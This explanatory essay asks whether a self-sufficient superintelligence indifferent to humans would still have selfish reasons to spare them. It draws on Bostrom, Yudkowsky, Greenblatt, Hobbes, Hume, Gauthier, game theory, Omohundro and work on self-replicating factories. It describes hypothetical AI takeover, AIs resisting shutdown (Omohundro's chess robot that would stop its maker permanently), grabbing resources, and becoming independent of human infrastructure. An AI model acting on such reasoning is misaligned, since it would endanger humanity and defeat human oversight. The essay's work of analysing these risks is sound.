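# Would a superintelligence that needs nobody have reason to be nice to humans?

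## What does the question ask, and what does it assume?

A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every task, including science, engineering and strategy. Philosophers, economists and AI researchers have long argued over how such a system would treat humans, and most of that argument concerns what it would want. The narrower question here is whether a superintelligence that wanted nothing for humans' sake and didn't need their help would still benefit from leaving them alone, making deals with them or looking after them.

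A superintelligence that needs nobody might have advanced nanotechnology, or molecular manufacturing, which is machinery that builds products, and more machinery, by placing molecules precisely. It could turn rock, seawater and sunlight into processors, power plants and weapons. In this scenario, its factories have no human workers and no human army can reach them, so it would win any conflict with humans. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, uses nanotechnology as his standard example of how a capable enough system could gain overwhelming power "independent of human infrastructure". If the technology works, and the AI's only aim is to calculate as many digits of pi as it can, would it have any reason not to build over the billions of people on Earth?

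Such a reason would have to be selfish, but only in the sense that it comes from the superintelligence's own goals. Those goals may have nothing to do with its comfort or glory; it might, for example, aim to calculate pi.

### Final goals and instrumental reasons

The question depends on the distinction between final goals and instrumental reasons. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental reason is a reason to do something because it serves a final goal. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the example of filling out a tax return. Hardly anyone enjoys this, but people do it because the trouble that follows from not filing would get in the way of most other things they want. They have a strong instrumental reason to file, even though none of their final goals involves tax forms.

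The same thing can matter both for its own sake and as a means to something else. Most humans value their own survival for its own sake. An AI that aims to calculate digits might protect itself even if it places no final value on survival, because it can't calculate them after someone has switched it off.

Instrumental reasons depend on circumstances. If income tax were abolished, people would no longer have a reason to file returns, though their deeper wants would be the same. Likewise, an AI that kept humans alive for instrumental reasons could lose those reasons if circumstances changed, without any change in what it ultimately wants.

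### Bostrom's two theses

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis implies that a mind far more intelligent than ours need not be kinder, though people often expect wisdom and kindness to grow together. He describes intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary," meaning that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, including counting the grains of sand on one island.

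Bostrom defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends, and his argument depends heavily on this narrow definition. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his own pain on every day except future Tuesdays. That man may be irrational, but he could still plan superbly. Similarly, even if there are moral facts that motivate anyone who fully grasps them, an agent might be unable to grasp them and still plan better than any human. Bostrom allows some limits to his thesis. A very unintelligent system may be unable to have complicated motives, and a highly intelligent one that urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis also concerns only what is possible, so it doesn't imply that the first superintelligence will care only about calculating pi, though Bostrom thinks such a goal would probably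 be easier to build in than humane ones.

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, denies that the thesis fits large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots. He argues that these models absorb human values along with human knowledge when they learn from human writing, and that these values let them pick out what is relevant in a situation. An intelligence without such values would, he argues, face the frame problem, because it would have to consider more combinations of actions and consequences than any physical computer could search. This argument seems to give stronger support for the claim that a capable AI must *know* what humans value than for the claim that it must share those values. A good con artist, for example, knows what matters to his victims without sharing their values. Even if every intelligence needs some sense of relevance, it might get that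 sense from goals quite unlike ours. Heylighen may still be right that an uncaring superintelligence is unlikely, but that would affect how often the nanotechnology case arises, not what the AI in it would do.

Even if goals can vary this freely, Bostrom thinks we can predict some of what an unknown superintelligence would do. His instrumental convergence thesis is that some things would make an agent likelier to succeed across "a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He lists self-preservation, keeping one's present final goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources, and gives molecular nanotechnology as an example of something useful to almost any goal. In *Instrumental Convergence*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares compare this to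 drivers, who have all sorts of destinations but almost all stop for fuel.

An agent with a modest goal can still want a lot of resources. Suppose an agent wants to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can use more resources to check that there really are 32, and then to check again. Each check is worth less than the last, but the agent will keep checking if it has nothing better to do and loses nothing by it.

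Several philosophers think Bostrom is too quick to infer that an agent will pursue something from the fact that it would help the agent reach its goals. Gallow (2024), in *Instrumental Divergence*, says that being a billionaire might help him get what he wants, but he is not at all likely to try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the money. An AI that wants only to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to gather resources, because doing so would delay the milk. Gallow then imagines an agent whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires, and asks which choices would tend to be rational for it. He finds a bias towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve the agent's present desires and give it more choices later, but none towards survival, technology or resources as such.

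Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic to Bostrom. He describes a situation by the set of lotteries open to the agent in it, where a lottery is a probability distribution over final outcomes. Situation A gives more power than situation B when A's set contains every lottery in B's and others too. An agent with randomly drawn goals is then more likely to choose A than B, since it loses no options and may gain a better one. But real choices usually add some options and remove others, and Tarsney proves that no ranking of all possible situations by power could reliably match what such an agent would choose. An agent that finds most outcomes nearly perfect wants protection against the few bad ones, while one that likes only a few outcomes wants the means to reach them.

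This difficulty shrinks as an agent's power approaches the maximum. An agent with absolute power can bring about any outcome with certainty, so no other position would serve its goals better, whatever they are. Near-absolute power is almost as good, and the AI with nanotechnology has roughly that much. The convergence thesis is therefore most reliable for this AI, at least as a prediction that it would want such power and hold on to it.

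What happens to humans is less clear. Tarsney points out that one person's power need not reduce another's. For example, if friends ordering a pizza would each go along with whoever spoke up, each has complete power over the toppings. Humans who cannot obstruct an AI take no power from it by existing, but they do take up land, energy and matter.

Bostrom applies both theses to the pi calculator. Orthogonality means that nobody can count on it to be benevolent, and convergence means that nobody can count on it to leave humans alone, since humans are physical resources and might be threats. He allows that circumstances could make human welfare the best route to the agent's own ends. But once it expected more digits of pi from destroying humans than from cooperating with them, Bostrom writes, "its behavior would instantly take a sinister turn". The question is pressing because how such an agent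 treats humans depends entirely on circumstances, and nanotechnology removes the most familiar circumstance in humans' favour, the agent's need for them.

### Three outcomes inside the word "nice"

Sparing humans means only leaving them alive with a habitat they can live in. Treating them well also means letting them keep their freedom and their numbers and live good lives. A weaker outcome than either is that the AI keeps some humans in some form, such as a few survivors in a sealed shelter or uploads, which are software copies of scanned brains.

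In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt says that, at the lower end of this scale, an AI would have to give up more to preserve the Earth than to keep human bodies alive, and more to keep bodies alive than to keep only uploads. An AI with a very slight motive to keep humans might therefore boil the oceans and house the survivors in a shelter. Whether keeping only uploads counts as survival is open to dispute. Greenblatt counts uploading as death if the person did not consent and would not accept it on reflection.

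A species can survive even when most of its population is lost. Yudkowsky and Soares point out in *But we still have horses. Why wouldn't AI keep us around?* that the horse population fell by more than 80 percent from its peak around 1910, as cars replaced horses. Horses still exist, and some have owners who dote on them. If the human population fell by as much, humanity would survive too, but the loss would be the worst event in human history. So even a sound argument that an AI would keep a few humans doesn't show that the rest would be safe.

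### Self-sufficiency and indifference

Yudkowsky and Soares write that humans could survive alongside a superintelligence if they stayed useful to it or if it cared about them. The question assumes that the superintelligence needs nobody, which rules out most ways of being useful, and that it doesn't already care about humans.

A self-sufficient agent can get, make, repair and defend everything it uses without anyone's help. An AI that ran on chips from human-staffed factories would have to keep the staff alive and willing to work, and that need alone would give it a reason to spare many people. A self-sufficient AI would not have that need, but it may still gain something from having others around, just as a person who can bake bread may still buy a loaf.

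An indifferent agent's final goals give no weight to what happens to humans, so assuming indifference rules out spite as well as kindness. If the AI cared about humans even slightly, that could be a reason to spare them whether or not they were useful.

Whether a real AI would be indifferent to humans is the most disputed point in this literature. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, finds it plausible that AIs will be at least somewhat nice to humans, as humans are to animals. *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly 'nice'?* is an attempt to advance his exchange with Soares. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares answers that making a highly capable AI care even a tiny bit about humans is almost as hard as the full problem of giving it the right goals. Greenblatt guesses that an AI is about 85 percent likely to have small motives to keep humans alive, but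 he includes motives that come from deals with outside parties, such as aliens who would give the AI something in return for human survival.

Greenblatt and Soares disagree much less about what would happen if AIs did not care about humans. Greenblatt accepts that if AIs had effectively all the power, did not care about humans and faced no outside incentives, every human would die, probably as a by-product of industrial expansion. Soares wrote his essay to explain why indifference would be fatal. The remaining question is whether AIs that did not care about humans would have outside incentives to keep them alive.

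The indifference assumption also defeats an objection that works well elsewhere, that agents have several values and some hold the others in check. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, notes that money would serve many of his goals, but that he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. He also asked the language model GPT-4o to imagine itself a superintelligence with the sole aim of curing cancer quickly, and asked whether it would consider giving every living human tumours to speed up the research. It refused on moral grounds. A chatbot's answer is weak evidence about a machine that has already taken control, but it counts slightly against the idea that AIs will care about only one thing. None of this helps humans if the agent is indifferent by stipulation, because that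 assumption removes moral concerns like Thorstad's.

An AI that is indifferent to humans might not stay so. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, suggest that an AI might rewrite its own goals to cooperate, bargain and promise more effectively. Bostrom had earlier described how an agent could make keeping its commitments a final goal and let others verify the change, so that they would be willing to deal with it. The agent would then value keeping its word as an end in itself, but it would have made the change for an instrumental reason, and only if someone could offer it something worth the trouble.

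### When an instrumental reason wins

An agent has enough instrumental reason to spare humans when the expected gain from sparing them, measured by the agent's own goals, exceeds the expected loss. The pi calculator would measure both in digits of pi. "Expected" means that the agent multiplies each possible gain or loss by its probability and adds up the results.

Even a small benefit would give the AI reason to spare humans if the cost were smaller still. Suppose, for illustration, that sparing them has a one-in-a-million chance of bringing the AI a gain worth a thousandth of everything it will ever own. The expected benefit is then a billionth of its total wealth, so the AI would spare humans if doing so cost a trillionth of that wealth, but not if it cost a millionth. Knowing only that humans would be nearly useless to the AI, or only that sparing them would cost it next to nothing, is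 therefore not enough to tell what it would do.

Yudkowsky and Soares seem to set a higher bar in *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*. They write that an AI would bother with humans only if humans were the best way for it to achieve some preference, and that for almost any preference they are not. *Not more paperclips* similarly argues that for a nice policy that yields some paperclips, a nastier one will generally yield more. According to the essay, people miss this because they argue with an imaginary paperclip maximiser as they would with a boss about a raise, looking for reasons why the outcome they want is good for the company.

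The warning is fair, but the higher bar is the same test with gains and losses fully counted. By sparing humans, the agent gives up whatever it could have made with the same land and energy, and the benefit includes only what it could not have got with fewer resources in some other way. Humans need not be the best instrument for every purpose, or even for any large one, but they have to be worth more to the agent than the next best use of the small share of resources they occupy. The pessimistic argument has to meet the same standard, by showing how much an AI would gain from humans' atoms and not only that it could gain something.

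Very small margins raise a practical problem. Redwood Research notes that people and organisations almost never act on tiny priorities unrelated to their main business, even ones that need few resources, because the attention and administration take more than the thing itself. An AI in the middle of a vast building programme might do better, but if it didn't, that overhead would have to be counted as part of what being nice to humans requires.

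Each of the three outcomes needs its own comparison. Suppose the AI values the variety of human experience as a source of useful information. *Not more paperclips* describes how it could get that information without keeping humans alive. It could take their brains apart, store what is in them, and simulate a far wider range of minds and situations. If the archive gives the AI nearly all it wanted, living humans add only the small remainder, and that remainder has to be worth all the extra resources needed to leave them a habitat.

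## Do the strong have a selfish reason to be just to the weak?

Philosophers were debating more than two thousand years ago whether a person who could wrong others and get away with it would still have a selfish reason not to. Justice in these debates mostly means leaving other people's lives and property alone and keeping agreements with them. An AI with a selfish reason to be just to humans would therefore respect their property and keep its agreements with them, as well as spare their lives.

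### The ring of Gyges

In book II of Plato's *The Republic*, Glaucon argues against justice in the hope that Socrates will refute him. He says most people think it best to do wrong without being punished and worst to suffer wrong without being able to retaliate. Since hardly anyone can count on the first and everyone fears the second, people agree not to wrong each other. Justice, on this account, is a compromise among those too weak to do better, and a man strong enough to refuse such an agreement "would be mad" to accept it.

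Glaucon backs this up with the story of Gyges, a shepherd who finds a gold ring that makes him invisible when he turns it on his finger. Gyges uses it to seduce the queen, kill the king and take the throne. Glaucon says that if a just man and an unjust man each had such a ring, both would steal and kill as they pleased.

Gyges's ring gives him secrecy but not strength. He still has to live among people who might turn on him if they found out what he had done, which is why Glaucon's perfectly unjust man also keeps a spotless reputation. An AI with its own factories and defences could act unjustly in the open. Glaucon's brother Adeimantus raises a worry that would apply even to such an AI, that the gods see everything and nobody can compel them. He replies, on behalf of the unjust, that the gods may not exist, may not care, or may accept a share of the gains.

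Socrates answers that justice is a healthy order of the soul, in which reason governs anger and appetite. He argues that the tyrant who takes whatever he wants is the most wretched of men because his appetites rule him. If he is right, Gyges harmed himself. But this argument depends on a mind like a human's, with parts that conflict. An AI that wants only to calculate digits of pi has no unruly appetites, so it could build over a city without any disorder in its thinking.

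In book I of the Republic, Socrates argues that even a gang of thieves must treat one another justly or they can't act together. An AI running as thousands of copies might need its copies to treat one another justly for the same reason. But this wouldn't protect humans, just as the thieves' justice toward one another doesn't protect the people they rob.

### Hobbes and Hume on unequal power

Thomas Hobbes shares Glaucon's view that justice begins in a bargain, and in *Leviathan* (1651) he explains why even strong people would want one. Some people are stronger or cleverer than others, he writes in chapter 13, but never by enough to make them safe, because "the weakest has strength enough to kill the strongest", by secret plotting or by joining forces with others. People of similar ability have similar hopes of getting what they want, so when two of them want the same thing they become enemies,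 and fear of attack gives each a reason to strike first. Without a common power over them, they live in a war of all against all, where nobody can farm, trade or build in safety. So everyone, including the strongest, gains by giving up the right to take whatever they like, provided the others do too.

In chapter 15 of Leviathan, Hobbes answers an objector he calls the Foole, who agrees that covenants are useful but says it is reasonable to break them whenever doing so is to one's advantage. Hobbes replies that we should judge an action by what the agent could foresee, not by a lucky result. He argues that nobody in a state of war can survive without allies, and that a man who thinks it reasonable to cheat his allies can join or stay in a society only if the others misjudge him. He can't sensibly rely on their mistakes for his survival. This is a good reply to a Foole who needs allies, but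 one who could feed and defend himself alone would lose nothing by being expelled.

Hobbes seems to have seen that the bargain that protects everyone else wouldn't bind someone too powerful to resist. In chapter 31 of Leviathan, he says God's right to rule comes from irresistible power, not from having created us. People laid down their natural right to everything because none of them could safely use it. A man whose power nobody could resist, Hobbes says, would have had no reason to lay it down, and could have ruled the rest at his own discretion. This "right" is only a freedom from obligation, so it doesn't give him a reason to hurt people, and he would need something to gain by it.

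David Hume comes closest to the AI case, in section III of *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). He imagines rational creatures among us who are so weak in body and mind that they are "incapable of all resistance" and could never make us feel their resentment. We would owe them gentle treatment out of humanity, he says, but strictly speaking we would owe them no justice, and they could own nothing except by our permission. Hume thinks people keep rules of property because the rules are useful among people who can make trouble for one another, and that the rules have no use where ignoring them never brings any inconvenience.

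He adds three real cases. Humans stand in this relation to animals. Europeans imagined that they stood in it to the native peoples of America, and treated them neither justly nor humanely. Men in many countries have had enough force to keep women in something like slavery, yet women have commonly won a share of the rights of society because men wanted their company and affection. The last case matters most here because it shows that someone who could never win a fight may still have leverage over the strong, if the strong want something that force can't easily get. Without such leverage, Hume's creatures depend on compassion, which an indifferent AI lacks.

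### Gauthier's constrained maximisers

The philosopher David Gauthier made the most ambitious modern attempt to derive morality from self-interest, in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He begins with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two parties each choose whether to cooperate or to take advantage of the other. If both cooperate, each gets 2. If both take advantage, each gets 1. If only one does, that party gets 3 and the other gets 0. Each party does better by taking advantage, whatever the other does, since 3 is more than 2 and 1 is more than 0. So two parties who reason this way get 1 each when they could have had 2.

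Gauthier calls someone who always picks the most profitable action a straightforward maximiser. A constrained maximiser cooperates with people who seem likely to cooperate in return, provided this leaves her better off than if nobody cooperated. She takes advantage of anyone else. If people could read each other's characters perfectly, constrained maximisers would get a payoff of 2 from one another, while straightforward maximisers would get 1 from everyone. A selfish person who could choose which to be would then choose to be a constrained maximiser.

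People can't read each other perfectly, so Gauthier asks how well they must do it for constraint to be in their interest. Constrained maximisers cooperate with people they take to be their own kind, while straightforward maximisers cheat when they can gain by it. Suppose the two types are equally common. Two people who cooperate get 2 each, two who don't get 1 each, and a cheat gets 3 while his victim gets 0. If constrained maximisers recognise each other 80 percent of the time and straightforward maximisers fool them 20 percent of the time, the constrained average 1.3 and the straightforward 1.2. If they are fooled 40 percent of the time, the constrained average 1.2 and the straightforward 1.4. With these payoffs and equal numbers, constrained maximisers do better only if they recognise each other more than three times as often as cheats fool them.

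Critics object that even if a cooperative character has benefited an agent so far, the agent still gains more by taking from others when the moment of choice comes. Gauthier answers that if it is rational to have a disposition, it is rational to act on it. This dispute would matter for an AI that had made promises to humans while it still needed them. If its disposition to keep promises were a mechanism it could remove, it would have a reason to remove it once humans had nothing left to offer. If it had come to value promise-keeping as an end in itself, it would have no such reason, but then it would have a final goal that protects humans.

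Even if Gauthier is right about that, his argument assumes a gain that both sides can get only by cooperating. The table shows one party's payoffs in the game above, then those of a party strong enough to take what it wants whether or not the other side cooperates.

| What happens | Payoff to one of two equals | Payoff to the strong party |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 | 2 |
| It takes, the other cooperates | 3 | 3 |
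| Both take | 1 | 3 |
| It cooperates, the other takes | 0 | 2 |

The strong party gets 3 by taking and 2 by cooperating, whatever the weak party does. This is no longer a prisoner's dilemma, because the strong party doesn't prefer mutual cooperation to mutual taking. A constrained maximiser in its position would take without violating her principles, since she constrains herself only where cooperation is better for her than the alternative. Gauthier accepts this, saying that humans benefit from dealing with horses but do not cooperate with them. When one party does best by coercing another, his theory gives it no reason to stop.

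He does rule out coercion as a starting point for bargains. In his story, masters offer to put away the whips if their slaves will keep serving voluntarily, which would spare the slaves pain and the masters expense. The slaves accept and, once free, see no reason to keep serving. Bargains that rest on past coercion don't last, so anyone who wants willing partners has to begin from fairer terms. But the masters had a reason to bargain only because they wanted the slaves' work. An AI that wants the land under a town and nothing from the people in it doesn't have that reason.

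If taking is risky, the strong party can again gain from agreement. Suppose it gets 3 if it wins a conflict, 0 if it loses, and 2 if it keeps the peace. It does better by fighting only if its chance of winning is above two thirds. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, argues that for AIs that might beat humanity but can't be sure of it, a lower chance of success makes cooperation more attractive relative to conflict. So a powerful AI may have good selfish reasons to deal fairly with humans for a time, but they would disappear as it became sure of winning.

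### What repeated dealings add

Most dealings are repeated, and many philosophers and economists think repetition explains cooperation better than Gauthier's dispositions do. *Morals by Convention*, a thesis partly in reply to Gauthier, argues that moral behaviour develops from repeated interaction, and that established conventions let people know what to expect from each other.

Suppose the two equals play the same game again and again, and each cooperates until the other takes, then takes in every later round. Whether cooperation lasts depends on their discount factors, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that measure how much each player values a gain in the next round relative to the same gain now. A player who takes first gets 3 once and then 1 in every later round, instead of 2 every round. With these payoffs, continuing to cooperate is at least as good for him whenever his discount factor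 is one half or more.

The threat works because either party can cut the other's payoff from 2 to 1 by refusing to cooperate. The strong party in the table gets 3 in every round by taking, so the weak party can't threaten to lower its payoff. Patience doesn't give the strong party a reason to cooperate, because 3 in every round still adds up to more than 2 in every round.

The strong may also depend on the weak only in part. Let *x* be what the strong party would get in each round after the weak stopped cooperating. It gains 1 by breaking the deal and then loses 2 − *x* in every later round, so it keeps the deal only if its discount factor is at least 1/(3 − *x*). That threshold is one half when *x* is 1 and about 0.91 when *x* is 1.9. Once *x* reaches 2, even a perfectly patient agent gains nothing by keeping the deal. So the closer an agent gets to self-sufficiency, the more patient it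 must be for its dealings with the weak to hold. A ruler who lives off his subjects' harvests is far from self-sufficient, since dead or ruined subjects grow nothing for him.

The folk theorem in game theory is a general result of this kind. Roughly, if the players are patient enough, repeated play can support any outcome that gives each of them more than it could guarantee itself if all the others opposed it. A self-sufficient AI facing only humans could guarantee itself nearly everything it wants. The theorem still allows outcomes in which humans get something, but only ones in which the AI gives up almost nothing compared with what it could get without cooperating.

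### Buchanan's criticism and Vanderschraaf's model

Many philosophers take the exclusion of the weak as proof that something is wrong with the approach. In *Justice as Reciprocity versus Subject-Centered Justice* (1990), Allen Buchanan argues that basic rights should not depend on what a person can contribute. He prefers to base them on what the person is like, including their needs and capacities.

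Buchanan argues that who counts as a contributor depends on how a society organises its work. Someone who can't read may be a full contributor among hunters but nearly unemployable in an economy based on office work. *The Limits of Reciprocity* (Schmidtz, 2012) quotes a passage in which Buchanan writes that a theory that ties justice to contribution can't be used to judge whether a society's choice of how to organise work was just. Schmidtz keeps reciprocity at the core of a just society, but holds that no single principle is more than one element of justice.

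Buchanan may well be right that the strong can owe the weak justice, but he hasn't shown that being just benefits the strong. An agent that cares only about pi could accept his whole argument and act no differently. His point about frameworks does apply, though. An AI that designed a whole economy would also decide whether that economy had any place for human effort, so it would be partly responsible if humans were useless to it. It would still need a reason to choose a design with a place for them.

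The philosopher Peter Vanderschraaf tries to show that the strong have a reason to be just to the weak from self-interest alone. *Sharing with the vulnerable?* (Eriksson, 2022) describes the theory in Vanderschraaf's book *Strategic Justice* (2019), on which justice consists of the principles that rational, self-interested agents would choose to settle their partly conflicting interests. Vanderschraaf calls people vulnerable if nothing they can do would add to what cooperation produces. He thinks a theory that gives them none of the benefits of cooperation is not a proper account of justice. *Hume and Vanderschraaf* (Sugden, 2021) explains that his answer builds on Sugden's Mutual Aid Game, in which people who may need help later help others now. Vanderschraaf adds people to the game who will need help and can never return it.

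A simplified version with invented numbers shows how the able could come to help the vulnerable. In each round, an able person gains 5 from the help of other able people, loses 2 by helping them, and loses 1 by helping a vulnerable person, for a net gain of 2. Suppose the able follow a convention that anyone who refuses to help a person in good standing, vulnerable or not, gets no help from then on. If she breaks the rule, she does best to refuse everyone that round, which saves her 3 but forfeits the net gain of 2 in every later round. With a discount factor of 0.6 or more, she does at least as well by helping, because her peers' help depends on it, even though the vulnerable person can neither repay nor punish her.

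This works only if there are several able parties and each expects to need something that the others can refuse. They must also keep meeting, care enough about later rounds, and find out who refused whom. Above all, their convention has to cover the vulnerable. Able people could just as well help only one another, and in the example each of them would then gain a net 3 per round instead of 2. Self-interest will sustain the generous convention once it is in place, but it doesn't give the able a reason to choose it over helping only one another, and they would all gain if they could switch together.

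Critics of justice as mutual advantage press hardest on whether it protects the vulnerable. *Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage* separates the objection that such a theory can't protect them, which a single working model refutes, from the objection that it doesn't guarantee their protection. Eriksson argues that Vanderschraaf has answered the wrong objection, since justice requires equal basic concern for everyone in all relevant situations and his model delivers only some concern in some of them. Vanderschraaf sees the opposite danger, that his theory may include too much, because self-interested people could be bound to protect embryos or certain animals if their convention happened to cover them.

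If we care only about whether the weak would survive, a reason that holds under the right conditions is worth having, even if it falls short of justice. If conventions can protect animals, they could protect humans in a world of AIs. But the AI would have to live among other powerful agents whose help it wanted and who had, for some reason, made that help depend on how it treated humans. Without these peers, the AI in the example loses 1 in every round and gets nothing in return.

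### Is cooperation itself a convergent goal?

The AI researcher Mark Waser thinks that any sufficiently far-sighted agent would want a community. His main opponent is Steve Omohundro, whose work on AI drives preceded Bostrom's convergence thesis. In *The basic AI drives* (2008), Omohundro argues that sufficiently advanced AIs of almost any design will tend to improve themselves, behave more like rational economic agents, protect themselves and their goals, and acquire resources and use them efficiently. He calls these tendencies drives because an AI will have them unless something explicitly counteracts them.

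In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) doesn't list cooperation as a drive. He treats it as one of several ways to get other agents' resources, which he says systems will want to do "by trade, manipulation, theft, domination, or murder". His example is a robot whose only goal is to win chess games against good players. It would break into computers to get more processing power, and if its maker kept trying to unplug it, it would try to stop him permanently, since nothing in its goal counts against murder. Omohundro compares the robot to a paranoid human sociopath fixated on chess, and concludes that designers should give AIs cooperative goals and that society should build laws and enforcement around these systems.

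Waser (2014), in *Implementing a Safe "Seed" Self*, adds community to his list of instrumental goals, alongside familiar ones such as survival, efficiency and self-improvement. He had argued earlier that an agent which never asks for help and ignores everyone else's interests does well only until others band together to attack it. *Waser's 3 Goals of Morality* turns the same reasoning into a resolution an agent might adopt, which is to be ethical and improve the community in order to get help, prevent interference and achieve its own goals. The community enforces this by punishing members who don't comply, if only by refusing to help them.

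This is close to Hobbes's answer to the Foole, and it fails in the same case, when one side is too powerful for the other to threaten. Waser reports that Joshua Fox and Carl Shulman asked in 2010 what would happen if an AI had that much power over humans. Waser answers that many diverse minds do better than one immense mind, citing the social scientist Scott Page's work on diversity in problem-solving. He concludes that sociability will always win out eventually, whether or not anyone can threaten the AI.

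Omohundro once suggested a different way for weaker agents to protect themselves. A summary on his website, Self-Aware Systems (2009), describes agents that make themselves so complicated that rivals must waste resources to understand and compete with them. Some weaker agents might be able to coexist with stronger ones if hard problems are easier to pose than to solve, which the summary ties to the unproved conjecture that P and NP differ. That could matter between two AIs competing for the same territory, but it seems much less useful to humans, because an AI could build over a city without understanding it.

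Now suppose that the AI has no peers. It doesn't need a community's assistance, and nobody can interfere with it, so two of Waser's three reasons no longer apply. The third is that varied minds solve problems better, which would help the AI achieve its own goals, since an AI with one way of thinking may have blind spots. But it could build its own varied set of minds, with different methods and training, and choose which ones to keep. Those minds might become rivals if their goals drifted, and Omohundro notes that a system is surer of its own commitment to its goals than of anyone else's. That gives humans one small advantage, because they think differently from the AI and are too weak to threaten it. This would save them only if it were worth more to the AI than what it would give up by sparing them.

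Waser doesn't trust self-interest to make an AI behave well in time. He concedes that a badly designed AI "could easily be sociopathic for long enough to be a problem", and wants engineers to build in moral emotions that the AI can't edit, including an unbreakable rule that no AI will want to be without peers. If he is right about far-sighted agents, an AI without peers will eventually come to value company, but humans would have to survive until then.

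## What would it take for an AI to need nobody?

An AI with no equals would still need people as long as they mined its metals, made its chips and kept its power stations running. To become self-sufficient, it would have to take over all this work and the work of everyone who supplies the miners and chip makers.

### From assemblers to desktop factories

Molecular manufacturing is the usual suggestion for how an AI could quickly stop needing people. The engineer K. Eric Drexler popularized the idea in *Engines of Creation* (1986). He pictured assemblers, machines smaller than a living cell that would build things molecule by molecule, including more assemblers. After thirty doublings, one assembler would become about a billion.

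Drexler later gave up this design. In the letter that opens the anniversary edition, *Engines of Creation 2.0*, Drexler (2006) writes that further study showed tiny self-copying machines to be needlessly complex and inefficient. He instead favours factories of desktop size or larger, in which fast-moving molecular parts join simple chemicals into finished goods. He expects a 10-kilogram factory to make 10 kilograms of products in a few hours or less, with raw materials as the main cost. The same factory could make laptops one day and solar sheeting the next.

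Experts have disagreed about whether this would work. The chemist Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate, called it impossible in a published exchange with Drexler in 2003. In 2006 a committee of the US National Research Council concluded that theorists could calculate such a system's speed and error rates but not predict them with confidence. GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* (2015) reports that the idea had received little academic attention and that there was no consensus that it was feasible.

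Even if Drexler's factory works, it would need prepared chemicals and electricity. An AI that owned one would still depend on whoever supplied them until it had used the factory to build its own chemical plants and power stations.

### What a closed loop contains

In 1980 a NASA study team designed a factory that could copy itself on the Moon. According to their report, *Self Replicating Lunar Factory* (1982), such a factory needs three kinds of closure. It has matter closure if it can do all the materials handling needed to build itself, energy closure if it can power the work, and information closure if it can direct the work. For each task, the team asked whether the factory could make every kind of thing it needed, in large enough amounts and fast enough.

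| What the loop needs | How the lunar factory would get it |
|---|---|
| Materials | Robots dig up soil, and a chemical plant extracts the elements |
| Energy | A roof of solar cells covers the whole site |
| Design and control | A central computer directs everything from mining to assembly |
| Quality control | Machines inspect assembled parts |
| Repair | Mobile robots fix the other machines |
| Waste handling | Leftover slag fills in the pit that the soil came from |
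| Defence | The computer sits partly underground, sheltered from radiation and impacts |

Building a set of machines that can make all their own parts is hard because each machine added to fill a gap needs parts of its own. If making each part requires one or more new parts on average, the list never ends. If the average stays at *r*, below one, a design that starts with *N* parts ends with *N*/(1 − *r*). A thousand parts would become 10,000 if *r* were 0.9, and 100,000 if it were 0.99.

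The team calculated how much lunar soil the factory would have to process for each kilogram of new factory. Between 2 and 14 kilograms of soil would supply more than 90 percent of the materials by weight, but supplying all of them would take 45 kilograms for a design that used only 18 elements and 2,984 for one that used 84. The engineers thought it might be cheaper to import the remaining 5 to 10 percent from Earth. They called such imports "vitamin parts" and gave microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments as examples.

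The lunar factory had no enemies, but an AI on Earth would have to protect its mines, solar farms and computers from people who wanted to shut it down. It would also have to keep inventing. In *Self-sufficient AI*, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra (2026) defines a self-sufficient AI population as one that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. Cotra points out that such a population would have to find new materials and power sources as old ones ran out, adapt to its own pollution and prepare for dangers such as geomagnetic storms.

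### Hanson's case against self-sufficiency

The economist Robin Hanson (1999), in *Dreams of Autarky*, argues that futurists overestimate how much independence future technology will bring. Until a few centuries ago, most people lived in small groups that made nearly everything they used. People have since grown far richer by specialising and trading, first across towns and then across the world, and the gains easily pay for shipping parts around the planet. Hanson suspects that futurists still imagine something like the self-sufficient tribes in which human minds evolved. He notes that hardly anyone wants to build a self-sufficient colony in Antarctica, even though it would be easier than building one in space.

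Hanson applies this to nanotechnology. When he wrote, manufacturing took up about 15 percent of GDP, and the physical capital for it, such as machines and buildings, took up about 5 percent. Nanotechnology by itself could make only this capital cheap, so even if the capital became free, the direct saving would be about 5 percent of GDP. To make the rest of manufacturing cheap, a factory would have to take any design, work out how to produce it, check the results, deal with the waste and recover from errors, all without human help. Hanson concludes that control over atoms is "far from sufficient" and that such a factory would also need very advanced AI.

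A superintelligence could supply that AI, so this part of the argument shows how self-sufficiency could come about more than it rules it out. An AI with ordinary robots and full automation would be closer to needing nobody than one with a nanofactory that needed human technicians to keep it running. The AI also wouldn't have to replace everything outside manufacturing. Much of the other 85 percent of GDP pays for things like haircuts and restaurant meals, which an AI whose goal is to calculate pi could do without, though it would still need mining, energy, transport and research.

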